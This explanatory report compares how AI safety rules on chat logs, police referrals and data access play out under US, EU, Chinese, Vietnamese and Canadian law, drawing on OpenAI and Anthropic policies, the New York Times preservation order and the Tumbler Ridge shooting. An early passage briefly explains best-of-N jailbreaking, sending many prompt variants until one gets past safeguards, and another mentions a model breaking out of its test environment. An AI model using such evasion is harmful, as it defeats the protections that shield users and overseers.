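# How the same AI safety rules work under different legal and surveillance systems

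## From a safety rule to its effect on a person

AI safety requirements are duties meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do. Legislatures impose some of them, and companies adopt others as their own policy. A company might have to keep logs of what people ask its chatbot, report a dangerous user to the police, check who its customers are, label the pictures its software makes, or let a government test a new model before release. How such a duty affects people depends partly on a country's institutional infrastructure (its courts, police powers, regulators, data-protection law, press and databases). The same duty, worded identically, can work tolerably in one country and expose people to punishment in another.

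Log-keeping is the easiest case to follow. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began keeping prompts and replies on its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did so because some attacks only show up across many requests. In one technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards, and a reviewer can learn very little from a single variation. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule somewhat. As of November 2026, eligible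 business customers can opt out for a limited time under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

If the police in the United States wanted one of those conversations, they would probably need a search warrant, which a judge issues only if they show probable cause. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies are "contents of electronic communications" under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on data that online services hold for their users. Courts have had few chances to rule on this, but federal agents have acted as if it were right by obtaining a warrant for a user's data at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and another for a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

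The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), in force since July 1, 2026, requires companies that provide internet services in the country to give user information to the cyber police of the Ministry of Public Security within 24 hours of a request, or within three hours in an emergency. The request can come by letter, email or telephone, and the clause does not mention a judge. Its wording is broad enough to cover a chatbot, but it leaves some details to government decrees, including whether "user information" covers the text of a conversation or only names, payment details and IP addresses (the network addresses from which people connect). Even the narrower definition would let the police find out whose account it is.

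### What the requirements produce

The most obvious product of a safety rule is a log, a stored history of prompts, replies and account activity that a retention law or company policy may require the company to keep for weeks or years. Safety rules also produce two kinds of report that sound alike but affect the user very differently. A referral is a company's own decision to tell the police about a user, without a police request. An incident report tells a regulator about a failure of the AI system, such as a model breaking out of its test environment.

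Identity verification means finding out who a user or customer is, by document, face scan, phone number or database. Real-name registration goes further: the law ties each account to a state-recognized identity. Age assurance means establishing that someone is above or below a certain age, which some methods can do without identifying the person. A provenance label is a visible mark or hidden data in a file that shows that AI made it and which service was used.

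In a government review, officials or testers working for them examine the model itself for dangerous abilities before or after release. Some proposals also cover hardware, with a mechanism inside an AI chip that reports on or limits the chip's use.

Some of these duties create data about users, such as logs of conversations, referrals and identity checks, and anyone who obtains that data can use it to find a person. Others create data about systems, such as incident reports and test results, which would not usually help the police find anyone. Labels can do either, depending on what they contain. A label that shows only that a machine made a picture is data about the picture, but one that includes an account number is also data about the person who requested it.

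Data about systems can still serve repression. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a national registry in China where, since March 2022, major platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms if those algorithms can affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". Major updates can trigger a security review. The filings give the state some control over the settings that determine what everyone sees, even though they identify no individual reader or writer.

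### Five links between the rule and the person

When a safety rule involves data about users, its effect on a person depends on what the company records, who holds the record, who can obtain it, what conduct counts as an offense, and what remedy a wronged person has.

Legislatures and companies decide what goes into the record, within whatever limits data-protection law sets. The usual failure is that the record is kept after it has served its purpose, or grows. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a chat on a consumer plan for up to two years if its automated systems flag the chat as a violation, and keeps the scores those systems assigned for up to seven years. Courts can also extend the period. During a lawsuit with The New York Times, OpenAI was under an order to keep consumer conversations indefinitely, which created an archive that nobody had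 designed for safety or policing. The order lasted until September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

Whoever stores the data is the record holder, whom the police can pressure. Contracts, corporate structure and laws on where data must be stored determine who that is. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Law on Cybersecurity Comes into Operation on 1 July 2026*, Vietnam requires covered companies to store certain user data inside the country and foreign ones to open a branch or representative office there. A local office means local staff, who are easier to pressure than a legal department in California. A company can also make itself less exposed to such pressure. Pfefferkorn recounts that Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with demands for lists of phones near a crime scene, after these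 had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

An access rule is the legal or practical condition under which an authority can obtain a record. Legislatures write these rules and courts enforce them, usually through legal process, meaning a formal demand such as a subpoena, court order or search warrant. Company policies cover some of what the law leaves open. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025) commits to giving American police the content of conversations only with a warrant or equivalent, and other account data with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval in advance. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Pfefferkorn points out that xAI's policy is looser and refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

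An access rule can fail because judges approve whatever the police request, or because there are other legal ways to get the data. In the United States, a police warrant is the main way, but there are several others. In its reporting on government demands, Anthropic lists requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can reach content, and National Security Letters, which can reach limited information about a user's identity. Private parties can also seek user data. In the same lawsuit, the Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

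Legislatures and prosecutors decide what counts as an offense, and constitutional courts can check them where they are willing to. Protected conduct is speech, belief, association or protest that international human rights law protects, regardless of local law. When local law makes protected conduct a crime, a person can be harmed even if every official involved follows the rules exactly. Vietnam's cybersecurity law prohibits "propaganda against the State", which includes insulting leaders and national heroes. *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* (Alam, 2026) reports a fine of about $285, shortly before the new law took effect, for joke photos of rice grains popping into popcorn in a heatwave, and another penalty for sharing a ghost story. Those penalties were for public posts, not chatbot conversations, but they suggest how minor the punished speech can be.

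How a government defines "safety" can widen what counts as an offense. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) presents research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose analysts concluded that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing. Under a definition like that, a duty to log and investigate "misuse" could routinely cover criticism of the government.

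To get a remedy, a person must first find out that their data was disclosed, and then rely on courts, data-protection regulators and the press. OpenAI's policy is to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or there is an exceptional circumstance such as an emergency. Vietnam's law forbids officials and others from abusing cybersecurity work to infringe people's lawful rights. But the ministry that sends the requests also administers the law, so a complainant would need another body able and willing to rule against the ministry.

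### A rough count of the harm

The middle of this chain can be put as a multiplication:

*people wrongly harmed = records held × share the authorities obtain × share of those used against protected conduct*

In an invented example, a company holds a million records, each about a different person. In one country, the authorities obtain 0.01% of them, or 100 records, and misuse 1% of those, which harms one person. In another country, the authorities obtain all million and misuse only 0.1%, which harms a thousand people. Officials in the second country are ten times less likely to misuse each record they obtain, but the access rule lets them obtain 10,000 times as many, so their better conduct does not make up for the wider access.

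Actual figures for the middle term are small in places that require legal process. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data on 84 accounts in response. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one user in ten million, a thousandth of the 0.01% above. Requests are increasing, though. OpenAI counted 13 in the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026.

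The authorities also obtain information without demanding it. In those same six months of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. OpenAI says the center reviews the reports and passes them on to law enforcement. The number of reports is about 160 times the number of government requests of all kinds, though several reports can concern the same user. Company transparency reports are a poor source for the share of records that officials use against protected conduct, because companies rarely see what happens to data after they hand it over.

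The formula treats its terms as independent, but they probably aren't. A government that insists on obtaining everything may be doing so to find its critics.

The count also leaves out self-censorship, leaks and honest mistakes. People can fall silent without the police obtaining any records. Alam describes a pro-Palestinian account in Vietnam that announced in March 2026, months before the new law took effect, that it would delete its posts calling for boycotts. Leaks are left out because a thief or a dishonest employee can take records without a rule that grants access. To show how mistakes can happen, Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people for ten real threats and is 99% accurate. Even if no official meant any harm, it would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

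The formula's largest omission is the harm that the rule prevents, which has to be weighed against the harm it causes. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended its 30-day logs by pointing to attempted fraud, sophisticated cyberattacks and the theft of customers' credentials, which it said were hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Stored chats can also help in ordinary criminal cases. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that what may have been the first American demand to identify a ChatGPT user came from investigators of child sex crimes.

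### Function creep, dual use and two rough labels

In *Criminal Data Function Creep*, a study of automated background checks, Lageson (2026) defines function creep as "the unintended use of data for another purpose". The term also fits legal powers that officials stretch beyond their original aim. China's pandemic health codes are a clear example. A person's green, yellow or red code determined whether they could travel or enter public places, and people who turned red often had no clear explanation and no workable appeal. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, Anastasopoulos and Lian write, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to protest, which required no new database or app.

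Function creep happens to data and powers over time, whereas a dual-use technology has both a protective or civilian use and a harmful or military one from the start. Lawful interception, a capability built into communications networks so that authorized officials can monitor chosen users, is dual-use. The equipment works equally well on a kidnapper and on a journalist, and the law determines who may authorize which uses.

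The labels "democratic" and "authoritarian" are a useful but rough guide to whether the chain from a safety rule to its effect on a person holds, because rules on access to user data differ within each group. OpenAI's American company will release non-content data to American police on a subpoena, while its Irish company, which serves most of Europe, requires Irish police to have an order authorized by a judge. The rules also change. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in Chatrie v. United States that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, when they obtain even a few hours of a phone's location history from a technology company (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Before the decision, Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome would settle how the same principle applies to chatbots.

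AI systems can enable authoritarian practices in both democratic and authoritarian countries. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarizes a study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez of six systems, including American license-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, a Dutch welfare-fraud detector and the police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state monitors Uyghurs most closely. The researchers found control of information and preemptive repression in the Chinese and Russian systems, and safeguards that existed mostly for show in the American and Israeli ones. They acknowledge that six systems are too few to generalize from. They also report that they could learn more about the technical workings of the Xinjiang platform than about those of the American license-plate reader.

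## Logs: what is kept and who can read it

An AI log records each event as a separate entry. A chatbot's entry contains the account, the prompt and the reply, and can also include the time and any score a safety filter gave the exchange. Logs of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, can also include tool calls, meaning each command the model ran, page it opened or email it sent. A well-designed log also identifies any employee who later read the exchange.

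Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. An engineer can use the log to work out which instruction the agent was following, which command deleted the files and whether a person approved it. Without a log, the engineer has to guess or ask the agent, whose explanation may be wrong.

Logs also help companies find misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts of Russian origin that promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel. Investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader influence operation. Tracing links like these would be hard if every conversation were deleted as soon as it ended.

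Companies also need records to correct their own mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. A reviewer can't decide an appeal fairly without some record of what the user did.

### Event logs and stored conversations

These jobs need different records. An event log records when a system ran, what it searched and whether it failed, while a stored conversation includes what a person typed. People call both of them "logs", so it is hard to tell from the word alone what data a rule will cause to be stored.

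Article 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets the minimum contents of event logs for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If the system wrongly matches a passerby to a wanted man, the log shows which officers confirmed the match. It also contains the passerby's face, but the Act doesn't require it to include the faces of everyone else who walked past.

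Stored conversations are much more revealing. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, pointed out at a meeting that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. AI companies may also keep what they have inferred about a user. Agents make the problem bigger, because one with access to someone's email and browser may handle private messages, screenshots and passwords. Some of that material concerns people who have never used the product but wrote to someone who does.

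An event log can still expose a person. Suppose an anonymous cartoon of a president appears online at 9:14 one evening, and an image generator's log shows that only one account in that city made a picture at 9:12. The police would have a suspect even without the prompt.

### Two six-month rules

The EU and China both require certain organizations to keep logs for at least six months. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, such as a bank or a police force. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical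 devices. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so these articles don't normally require OpenAI to keep users' conversations.

The European duty has not started yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to delay the start. The duty now begins on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU delayed them chiefly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cooley, a law firm, lists a deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Some police systems could therefore run for more than three and a half years without the required logs,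 which would be among the most useful for holding officials to account.

Since 2017, China has required network operators to monitor and record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. This rule moved from Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law to Article 23 when amendments took effect on January 1, 2026, though many guides still cite the old number. Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* reproduces the official Chinese text. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* explains that operators' duties did not change but the penalties did, including those for failing to keep logs. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) adds that the amendments increased fines and extended the law's reach abroad.

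| | EU AI Act | China's Cybersecurity Law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems | Networks of any kind in China, including those behind AI services |
| Contents | Events in the life of the system | Network operation and security incidents |
| Holder | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Network operator |
| Access rule | Regulators on a reasoned request; police under national criminal procedure | Police and state security agencies, with official approval but no general need for a court order |
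| Notice to the person | Required in principle; police can delay or withhold it | Required in principle; officials can skip it for secrecy or if it would impede their work |
| Court review | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice | Administrative courts do not hear challenges to criminal investigation measures |
| Remedy | Complaint to a regulator, lawsuit, compensation | Complaint or lawsuit against a company; against the police, mainly a complaint to the police or prosecutors |

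The retention clauses are quite similar. Both set a minimum period but no maximum, and neither mentions prompts. Both jurisdictions also have a general privacy law under which a company should keep personal data no longer than necessary, but they differ in which law takes precedence. In the EU, data-protection law takes precedence over Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, so a company might have to delete some personal data before the six months are up. In China, the Personal Information Protection Law's limit on retention does not apply when another law sets a period, as the Cybersecurity Law does.

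Chinese regulators do enforce privacy law against companies. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026), a news report on the amended Cybersecurity Law, describes a Beijing company's app that ran in the background and uploaded lists of what its users installed and deleted. It also asked for unnecessary access to their storage when they made AI avatars. The regulator decided that the company had collected more data than it needed, ordered it to stop, and fined it. A user in Beijing may therefore have real protection against an intrusive business.

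Chinese law offers weaker protection against the state. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are investigating crimes or protecting national security. The Data Security Law requires "strict" approval before these agencies demand data, but the approval need not come from a judge, and Chinese courts cannot strike down the statute.

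The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telephone and internet companies to keep data about everyone's communications, though not the content, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, partly because it set no objective limits on the authorities' access to the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve that access first. In later rulings, the court accepted general retention for a limited time where a country faces a serious threat to its national security.

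The EU's exceptions for the police and security services are wide. The AI Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, and it applies less strictly to police systems than to others. Police who run facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect need authorization from a judge or from an administrative body whose decisions a court can review. They can request it up to 48 hours after they start, and they don't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the offense. They register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Cooley notes that supervision in law enforcement stays mainly with national authorities, so its effectiveness depends very much on how independent those authorities are in each member state.

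China's rule covers far more services than the EU's, and police can more easily access the logs kept under it. But the rule alone does not require companies to store what people say to a chatbot. Other Chinese rules add to what companies must keep, including one on AI-made content that has no visible label.

### A demand for ChatGPT data

OpenAI stores conversations mainly because users expect to find their old chats again. If a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days.

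Suppose a detective in Ohio wants to know what a local suspect asked ChatGPT. Under the OpenAI policy in force since January 1, 2026, the demand goes to OpenAI's American company, because the user lives outside Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The detective submits it through an online portal and has to specify the account, the kinds of records and the period. Because the suspect might delete everything in the meantime, the detective can start with a preservation request, which doesn't need a judge's approval. OpenAI then preserves the account's data for 90 days, which can be extended by another 90.

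A detective with a subpoena gets only the suspect's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. Getting the chats, and any files in them, requires a warrant. Microsoft makes the same distinction for its own services.

Police outside the United States have two routes to the American company. The formal route runs between governments, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and ends in American legal process. It is slow, but a foreign officer can get the chat through it only if American law allows. Some countries can use a faster version under a special agreement with the United States.

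The other route is for a foreign government to ask OpenAI directly. OpenAI "may" disclose data if the demand would bind a company in the requesting country, and if disclosure is consistent with American law, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. The first condition would rule out few requests. A telephone call from Vietnam's cyber police might well satisfy it, since Vietnamese law lets them request user information by phone. The main safeguard therefore has to be the human rights condition, and OpenAI's staff decide whether a request meets it. They can probably refuse quite freely as long as the company has no employees in Hanoi.

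Officials can use the emergency exception without legal process, but they have to describe the danger, explain why there is no time to get a court order and show how the data would help. OpenAI decides case by case and seems to be strict. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

OpenAI promises users advance notice, which gives them a chance to hire a lawyer and object. If a court has ordered secrecy, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires. The company can also withhold notice when it would be counterproductive, for example when a thief has taken over the account.

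In a reverse search, the police start with the words and ask who typed them, instead of starting with a known suspect. American child-abuse investigators did this when they asked OpenAI to identify a user from prompts that the suspect had shared with an undercover officer. Abdalla considers their demand appropriately narrow and thinks it helped solve a disturbing case, but warns that the technique needs safeguards. The same kind of search could find everyone who asked a chatbot for directions to a banned demonstration. It works only if the company has kept the text and can connect it to an account, so whether the police can use it depends on storage decisions that engineers often make for convenience.

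### What the request figures show

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests. The second number in the table is how many requests led the company to hand over data.

| Company and period | Account data (non-content) | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 received, 43 led to disclosure | 13 received, 10 led to disclosure | 1 received, 1 led to disclosure |
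| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 received, 146 led to disclosure | 75 received, 62 led to disclosure | 10 received, 1 led to disclosure |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 received, 7 led to disclosure | 2 received, 2 led to disclosure | 0 |

For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports only the number of requests received. The total was 794, about eleven times the 71 received in the second half of 2024.

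Requests from investigators rose by about 157% from one half-year to the next, and growth in the number of ChatGPT users explains only a small part of that. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* now puts weekly users at over a billion, up from about 800 million in late 2025, so requests per user roughly doubled. The most likely explanation is that investigators have learned that chatbot records are worth requesting, in which case requests should keep rising.

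Content requests lead to disclosure more often than the others, even though content is more sensitive. In the second half of 2025, 83% of them did, compared with 65% of requests for account data. A judge has normally approved a warrant before OpenAI sees it, so the company has fewer grounds to refuse, whereas a judge has often not reviewed a subpoena. OpenAI does not break down its reasons for not disclosing data, and some requests may have concerned accounts that it could not find.

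Anthropic's numbers are very small, though they also began to rise in late 2025. It received two requests for content, covering eight accounts. In the same six months, it received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts. Its policy of sending agencies to the customer wherever possible also lowers the count. If a bank's employees use Claude, the police may get the chats from the bank without Anthropic knowing.

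Neither company's count includes secret national security requests, which American rules let companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of these for the second half of 2025, compared with 309 ordinary requests in the same period. Anthropic waits a year and then reports in narrower ranges. It reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

OpenAI's totals don't show which governments sent the requests or which of them got data. This omission matters even more for judging how the same policy works under different governments, because nobody outside OpenAI can check how its staff apply the human rights condition, or whether they have ever had to. OpenAI could easily publish a breakdown by country. *Government Information Requests*, from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, gives one for some of its requests.

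The tables also leave out anything the police obtained from a suspect's own phone and anything a company volunteered. OpenAI contacted the police without being asked more than 200 times in three months, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

### How a copyright case created an archive

The largest known expansion of OpenAI's stored conversations came from the New York Times lawsuit. The Times and other newspapers sued for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting chats that might contain it.

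Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused the newspapers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted these chats deleted and that privacy laws in many places gave them the right to demand it. By May the newspapers had submitted information suggesting that the number of deleted chats was significant, and OpenAI still had not told the court that it would keep them. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a privacy law required deletion.

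Under the order, pressing delete no longer erased most users' data. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and businesses that connected to OpenAI's models without a special agreement. According to OpenAI, it did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers whose contracts ruled out any storage, so large institutions with lawyers to negotiate for them could still have their data erased.

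OpenAI publicly opposed the order. In its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), it called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented" and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is probably true of some users, but people also delete chats about illnesses, marriages and employers. Treating deletion as a possible sign of guilt would be much more dangerous in a case about political speech.

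The two sides eventually reached an agreement, which the court approved in October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations had ended on September 26, after about four and a half months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI continues to hold what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The document doesn't explain the exception, but the reason is probably stricter data-protection law in those places.

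OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 website domains, wherever the users are. Many of the domains belong to obscure news sites, but the list includes the Deccan Herald, an established Indian newspaper. If its journalists have such accounts, their ability to erase their conversations now depends on an American copyright dispute.

OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the archive, and only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant also creates a legal obligation, so this assurance does not clearly rule out a police demand for a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in the summer of 2025 and that would no longer exist without the archive.

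The plaintiffs have also won access to chats that OpenAI kept in the ordinary course of business. According to OpenAI, they first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for a sample of 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a federal court upheld the orders for the sample on January 5, 2026. OpenAI complied after removing identifying details, and a confidentiality order limits how the plaintiffs can use the chats. The law firm Anderson Kill explains that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise accounts. It is unclear how well OpenAI removed the identifying details. Conversations are hard to anonymize because people can be identified by the events they describe.

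In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The two orders together cover 108 million logs. By comparison, OpenAI's ordinary disclosures of content to governments in the second half of 2025 involved 84 accounts. The newspapers are looking for their own articles and can't arrest anyone, so their access to the logs is much less threatening than police access would be.

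## Reporting users to the police

Police normally have to request a stored conversation, which gives a judge or a company lawyer a chance to refuse, but that stage is skipped when the company itself refers a user to the police. Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI chooses which users to refer came out after a mass shooting in Canada.

### From a flagged chat to a police officer

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for misuse, including signs that someone is planning violence. When the software flags an account, human reviewers decide whether the user broke the rules and, separately, whether to tell the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described both decisions in a letter to the Canadian government.

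OpenAI can ban users for breaking its rules, but before reporting them to the police it looks for an "imminent and credible risk", which roughly means that the user seems serious and likely to act soon. In August 2025 the company said that, to respect users' privacy, it was not reporting people who threatened to harm only themselves.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers from voluntarily giving the police the contents of messages. One of its few exceptions applies when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A company that thinks the Act covers chatbots would therefore be wary of reporting an alarming user who doesn't seem to pose an immediate danger.

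Next, the company has to choose which police force to tell. An IP address usually reveals the user's country but may point to the wrong town, and some users disguise their location. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must tell the authorities of the member state concerned. If it can't work out which state that is, it must tell the authorities in the state where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency. How far a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled.

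The company also has to decide how much to send the police. They need enough to find the person and judge the threat, so a name and one frightening sentence may be too little. The whole chat history would help them more, but it could also reveal the user's illnesses, debts and politics, which no judge has allowed them to see.

Once the company reports a user, it has little control over what the police do. Officers might do nothing, check whether the person owns guns, visit the home, or use the referral to apply for a warrant for everything else the company holds on the person. OpenAI's promise to notify users covers government requests, so a person it reports on its own initiative may never find out why the police came.

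### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it. The company did not tell the police because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

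She was also exchanging messages with an American, James Cody Bryant, on Discord, a chat service. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) describes an FBI complaint that quotes the messages. In August 2025 she wrote that she wanted to kill more people than the gunman at Montreal's École Polytechnique had in 1989, and compared a school, a Walmart and a mall as targets. American prosecutors charged Bryant in October 2026 with conspiracy to murder people in a foreign country. They allege that he gave her money and helped her plan. Discord reported the conversation to the authorities shortly after the attack.

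On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. At the local secondary school, she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier ban and put the number of people she injured at about 25.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on February 24, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that the company had already loosened its criteria for referring users to police, with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police,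 better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the software's thresholds. The letter does not mention reviewing other accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

OpenAI was technically right that the attack was not imminent, since it came eight months after the ban. That is a good reason not to rely so heavily on imminence. Someone who thinks about killing for months may never say anything that sounds urgent, and a ban removes the company's best way to tell whether the person is getting worse.

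The families argue that OpenAI had a warning and did not share it. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that school staff and students joined the relatives of victims, who had already filed seven lawsuits in California. British Columbia sued in September. Its most serious allegation, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), is that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the reviewers were able to recognize the danger, and the failure was in the leaders' decision.

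The province's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy" is harder to judge. The Discord messages in the complaint that name possible targets date from August, so officers who visited in June would not have found them. They might still have spoken to her family, looked for guns or kept an eye on her. OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company's motions list local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation among the issues. OpenAI will probably argue that others also missed chances to prevent the shooting.

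Relations between the two sides are poor. In the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that by September, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, was calling OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation inexcusable and disgraceful.

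OpenAI also fought to keep the chats sealed. On December 3, 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on December 8, except for passages about making weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). One of OpenAI's arguments relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling was about sealing, so it does not establish that the Act excludes chatbots. But it seems to weaken the argument that the Act covers chats, which is one of the main reasons to think American police need a warrant to get them.

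California has an older rule about warnings that the courts may find useful. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The analogy is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, while OpenAI's reviewers get a transcript from one of a billion users they don't know. But the transcript may contain things the user would never tell a therapist.

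### Canada's Bill C-34

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). Law professor Michael Geist counts it as the government's third attempt at an online harms law. The bill would set up a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large chatbot services, along with smaller ones that the government considers risky enough.

The bill would require the commission to publish guidelines on when a chatbot company "should" notify the RCMP, but it does not list reporting users among the companies' duties. The test is whether content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's old one, because suspicion is enough and the risk need not be imminent. Germany, by contrast, enacted a duty for large platforms to report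 certain posts to the federal police.

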